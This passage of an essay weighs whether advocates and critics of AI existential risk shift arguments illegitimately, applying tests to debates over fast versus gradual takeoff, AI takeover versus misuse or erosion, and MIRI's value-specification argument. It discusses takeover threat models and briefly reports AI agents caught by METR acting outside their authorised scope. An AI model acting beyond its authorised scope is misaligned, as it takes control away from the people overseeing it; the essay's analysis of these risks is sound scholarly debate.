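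The most direct test is whether rebutting one route to catastrophe lowered the advocate's overall probability by about as much as that route had contributed. But few people publish a figure for each route, and other news may have changed their estimate in the meantime. If the routes are rivals, as fast and slow takeoff are, ruling one out makes the other more likely, so the overall probability may not need to fall at all.

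*Does the advocate keep the concession in later writing?* Someone who concedes a point to one audience and relies on it again with the next has not conceded it. Boudry quotes the philosopher André Kukla, who coined the name "reverse switcheroo" for retreating to a weaker claim and pretending to have meant it all along. A person who alternates between this and the opposite move can hold an indefensible position forever. Applying this test requires years of the advocate's writing. New evidence can justify returning to an abandoned argument, as long as the advocate says what the evidence is.

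*Does the second route avoid the premise that critics refuted?* If both routes need that premise, both fail. This is the easiest test to apply because readers don't need to know anything about the advocate. They may still miss an assumption that seems too obvious to mention, like those Wimsatt described in models of group selection.

*Is the conclusion still the same in severity, likelihood and recommended policy?* Boudry uses the term "deflationary revision" for rescuing a claim by making it mean less. Jehovah's Witnesses predicted that Christ would return in 1873 or 1874, and when nobody saw him, they said he had come as an invisible spirit. Freud traced all neuroses to repressed sexual desire, but when he had to explain the neuroses of soldiers, he stretched the concept of sexual desire to cover general self-love. Weakening a conclusion is often the right response to criticism, so an advocate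 fails this test only by weakening it without saying so.

Loose language makes a switch between scenarios hard to spot. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who warns of these dangers, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on existential risk, uses "existential threats" and "long-term risks" just as loosely.

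Advocates who have said in advance what would lower their confidence can't easily change the standard later. Popper asked everyone to do this, but Lakatos thought the demand too strict, because some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists if Popper had asked which experiment would make them give up their theory. An advocate can also name a condition that nobody will ever be able to check. A prediction that the advocate's opponents would not make is usually more informative than a promise to give up the argument.

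Some of these failures matter more than others, so counting how many tests an advocate passes would be a mistake. An advocate who never lowers their probability of catastrophe after clear refutations has a serious problem, even if they proposed every scenario early on. Never having said what would change their mind is less serious, because they may simply not have thought about it.

| Test | Fast to gradual takeoff | Takeover to misuse or gradual erosion | "Hard to specify values" to "won't care about them" |
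|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | Yes | In outline | Yes |
| Fall in probability | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable |
| Concession kept | In one case; otherwise not determinable | Not determinable | Partly |
| Refuted premise avoided | Yes | Misuse yes; erosion in some versions | Yes |
| Same conclusion | Weaker, with similar policy | Usually not | Same severity, different policy |
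| Conditions named in advance | Rarely | Rarely | Not in the texts at issue |

### From fast to gradual takeoff

The gradual version predates the criticism that changed many minds in the field by at least two years, since Christiano and Sotala had both described versions of it by 2016. It also doesn't depend on the disputed premise that a single AI would get far ahead of the others.

The revision was an improvement in one respect by Lakatos's standard. The gradual view predicts that people will catch weaker systems misbehaving first, which the sudden view did not predict. The AI agents that METR caught acting outside their authorised scope in 2026 fit that prediction. But they also fit the view of critics who expected ordinary engineering faults, so this was not a surprising prediction like Halley's.

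The conclusion became weaker. A researcher who summarised Adamczewski for colleagues expected people to deal with misalignment if takeoff was gradual. The researcher admitted that this expectation rested mostly on a general faith in humanity, because nobody had a good specific account of why the problem would not arise or how people would fix it. The researcher still recommended working on the problem. That is consistent, because a modest probability of disaster can justify research, though it would less easily justify a ban on building advanced AI.

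Nobody can determine whether the field's total probability fell by the right amount, because the survey by Clarke and colleagues asked only how likely each scenario was, assuming a catastrophe had happened. Garfinkel kept his concession, since he raised his doubts in 2018 and repeated them at length in 2020. Yudkowsky never conceded that takeoff would be gradual, so he has none to keep. A 200-year takeoff would have reassured one of Adamczewski's readers, which counts as a condition named in advance, but nobody now alive will see whether it is met.

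### From takeover to misuse or gradual erosion

The case for misuse risk does not depend on the premises of a takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* explains that takeover scenarios usually assume an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, while misuse scenarios do not. It cites a 2022 study in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. That system had no hidden aims and was not capable of a takeover.

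Only some versions of the erosion scenario, in which people lose influence to AI, avoid the premises about misalignment. If people lose influence because competition forces companies and governments to replace them, the systems' aims may hardly matter. But a critic who has refuted misalignment has also refuted the version in which millions of slightly misaligned systems run the economy.

When an advocate switches scenarios, the severity of the conclusion usually changes, unless they have used the broad definition of existential catastrophe throughout. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* recommends using "existential risk" mainly for human extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. By that standard, an erosion of human influence that leaves everyone alive does not count. Even under the broad definition, the erosion would have to be permanent.

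The recommended policy should often change too, because measures against engineered pathogens may do nothing to stop a takeover.

The dates give only moderate support. Short descriptions of both alternatives existed by 2018, but the fullest case for gradual erosion came in 2024 and 2025. The tests of probability and concession give no result, because people who began discussing misuse or erosion seldom said whether they had given up on takeover. *Varieties of doom* alleges that many switched silently, but such silence could reflect evasion, an honest change of mind, or continued belief in takeover. Few advocates have named conditions in advance either, although for misuse they could easily do so by agreeing on what a larger trial with novices would have to show.

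The researcher who summarised Adamczewski distinguished well between the routes, calling misalignment without a jump a particularly important concern but saying of misuse and the other dangers, "I have no idea how likely the risks are". This lets readers tell the worry that is backed by an argument from those that are only possibilities.

### Would AI fail to understand, or fail to care?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some people also accused MIRI's writers of shifting their argument within the misalignment route. They said these writers had once warned that AI would not understand human values, but claimed to have meant only that AI would not care about them when language models turned out to understand them fairly well.

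*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) goes back to the older texts and rejects the popular version of the complaint. It appeared two years before Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize published their essay on unfalsifiable stories. The texts he quotes support him. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had written that the programmers' imperfect understanding would still govern a superintelligence "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda compared such a system to people who know why evolution made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. According to the agenda, working out the intended goals would not be enough, because "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them".

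Barnett's own charge concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes roughly as they would. An AI's understanding of human values is not enough, because the AI might lie about them or stay silent. Getting a powerful AI to act on the function is a separate problem. Barnett argues that MIRI's writers used to consider both problems hard, and that they should admit that value identification now looks easier.

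The older texts support him here too. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," Yudkowsky wrote. In 2016, Nate Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," Soares said. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

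Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving that difficulty. It generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer.

Soares remembers the history differently. In a remark that Barnett quotes, he recalled people saying that of course an AI could learn what it needed to about values by reading Wikipedia, but "the hard bit is in making it care". He did not particularly recall people arguing that humanity would be too foreign for an AI to understand. In another post he wrote that he had "long said" that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. This fits the 2017 agenda but not his remarks about the broom that year, when he described the critical work as both learning values well and making sure the system pursued what it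 learned.

MIRI's writers therefore pass the test of dates, because they said long before GPT-4 that an AI might understand people and not care. They also pass the test of the premise, because an AI could fail to care about values even if somebody had specified them perfectly. But they changed how much weight they gave to the problem of specifying values and the problem of making an AI care about them. Somebody who says that caring was always the hard part remembers only the half of the older case that GPT-4 weakened least.

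Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would so soon handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI". There were signs of the mistaken expectation in 2010, when somebody suggested that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett suspects that MIRI's writers expected AI to understand language only just before it became as capable as people, too late for anyone to use that understanding to make it safe. Bensinger's concession covers only the timing, not the claim that values are easier to specify than MIRI had thought.

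A defender of MIRI could object that a function that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person does may still rate some bizarre outcome much too highly, and that a powerful system would search for such errors. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement, and that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* didn't demand it, since the judgements the genie needed were already in the wisher's brain. He is right about the essay, but he also notes that early discussions on LessWrong dealt extensively with such edge cases, so the defender would not be inventing the worry to escape his objection.

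How much such a concession should matter depends on the chance of solving the other problem. Suppose somebody gave people a 50 percent chance of specifying values well enough and, if they did, a 10 percent chance of making an AI care about them. The chance of doing both would be 5 percent. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 90 percent, the chance of both would be 9 percent, so the chance of failure would fall only from 95 to 91 percent. If the chance of making an AI care had been 50 percent, the same increase would have cut the chance of failure from 75 to 55 percent. None of the texts that Barnett quotes gives separate figures for the two problems, so nobody can tell from them whether MIRI's writers revised their estimates enough.

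MIRI warns of a danger as severe as before, but the policy it favours has changed. In 2017, Soares emphasised research on learning values, while by 2024 MIRI wanted a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Good news about one of two problems can't by itself justify a more drastic policy, so MIRI needs bad news from elsewhere to explain the change. Faster AI progress than it expected would be enough, and Bensinger's concession is partly an admission that this happened. In the quoted texts, the writers do not say what discovery would have made them less worried.

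Commenters on the post offered some evidence of how such disputes arise without anyone cheating. One thought the whole community, not just MIRI, had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023. This person recalled that people in 2007 believed that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone. The commenter found many replies to Barnett defensive, and suspected that middle-aged people, perhaps including the commenter, easily forget that they once believed something else.

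Barnett also revised his case. About a year later, he wrote that his wording had been careless, and he restated one of his main ideas. He now said that many people around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a goal rigidly to its logical extreme, which current language models generally do not do. Here he is criticizing a wider community, and for literal-mindedness more than for the value identification problem. But he said the restatement was not identical to the original post, so readers could see what he had changed.

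### Advocates who revised their estimates

Several advocates have made concessions, though the arguments about Yudkowsky alone might suggest otherwise. Ngo and Garfinkel came to find the classic arguments less convincing, and most respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered the share they gave to the *Superintelligence* scenario. *Varieties of doom* replaces an earlier single figure with seven separate kinds of doom.

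These revisions show that some advocates do change their minds, but not whether anyone's total risk estimate fell by the right amount, because none includes totals from both before and after a rebuttal. An advocate could easily publish both. For example, an advocate might assign 8 percent to a fast takeover, 5 percent to a slower one, 3 percent to misuse and 4 percent to erosion, for a total of 18.6 percent if the risks are independent. If a critic later ruled out the fast takeover, the advocate would keep the old list, date it, and add the new total of 11.5 percent beside it.

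### Critics who change their reasons

Sceptics can move the goalposts too, for example by saying that human-level AI is impossible, then that it is far off, and then that people will be able to control it. Suppose a critic thinks such AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 percent. If progress persuades the critic that arrival is 80 percent likely, the overall chance should rise to 16 percent. A critic who still says 0.2 percent has implicitly lowered the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if it arrived from 20 percent to 0.25 percent, and should explain why.

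A hostile reader could piece together a retreat like this from Barnett's writings. In March 2022, he objected to a claim on Holden Karnofsky's blog that arguments for AI taking until after 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent", saying he had given some. Karnofsky replied in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that these were reasons AI might take longer, other things being equal, and not a forecast. By 2023, Barnett was arguing that language models had made part of alignment look easier. He gives another reason for optimism in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he says that even unaligned AIs would probably campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people rather than overthrow institutions by force. He adds that he is not claiming AIs will never become smarter than humans.

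The tests do not support the accusation that Barnett retreated. In 2022 he disputed whether certain arguments existed, which does not show that he expected AI to arrive only after 2100. His argument about trade does not rely on any premise about alignment, since it is meant to hold even if alignment fails. He has two separate reasons to think things will go well, just as an advocate may have two separate routes to catastrophe.

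The argument about trade has its own weakness. Both sides can gain from trade, but a much stronger side may gain more by taking what it wants. People could also keep trading while earning too little to live on, which is close to what advocates of the erosion scenario fear.

In 2024 Barnett put the chance of doom below 20 percent, but without comparable earlier and later figures, nobody can tell whether he revised his estimate properly in response to evidence. In a note to his 2023 post, however, he predicted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and said he might bet against anyone who doubted it. Losing such a bet would have counted against his view of value identification, though not directly against his optimism about catastrophe.

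In an April 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised several objections at once. She called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She also did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and she said that focusing on the danger distracts from more important present problems. One interview can't show a shift over time, so most of the tests do not apply to her.

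However, her point about attention supports a different conclusion from the others. It is about what people should discuss, and the danger could be real even if discussing it had bad effects. A critic who turns to this point after losing an argument about likelihood has changed the subject, much as an advocate does by moving from extinction to unemployment. Some critics add that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds no evidence for this and suggests that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the worry.
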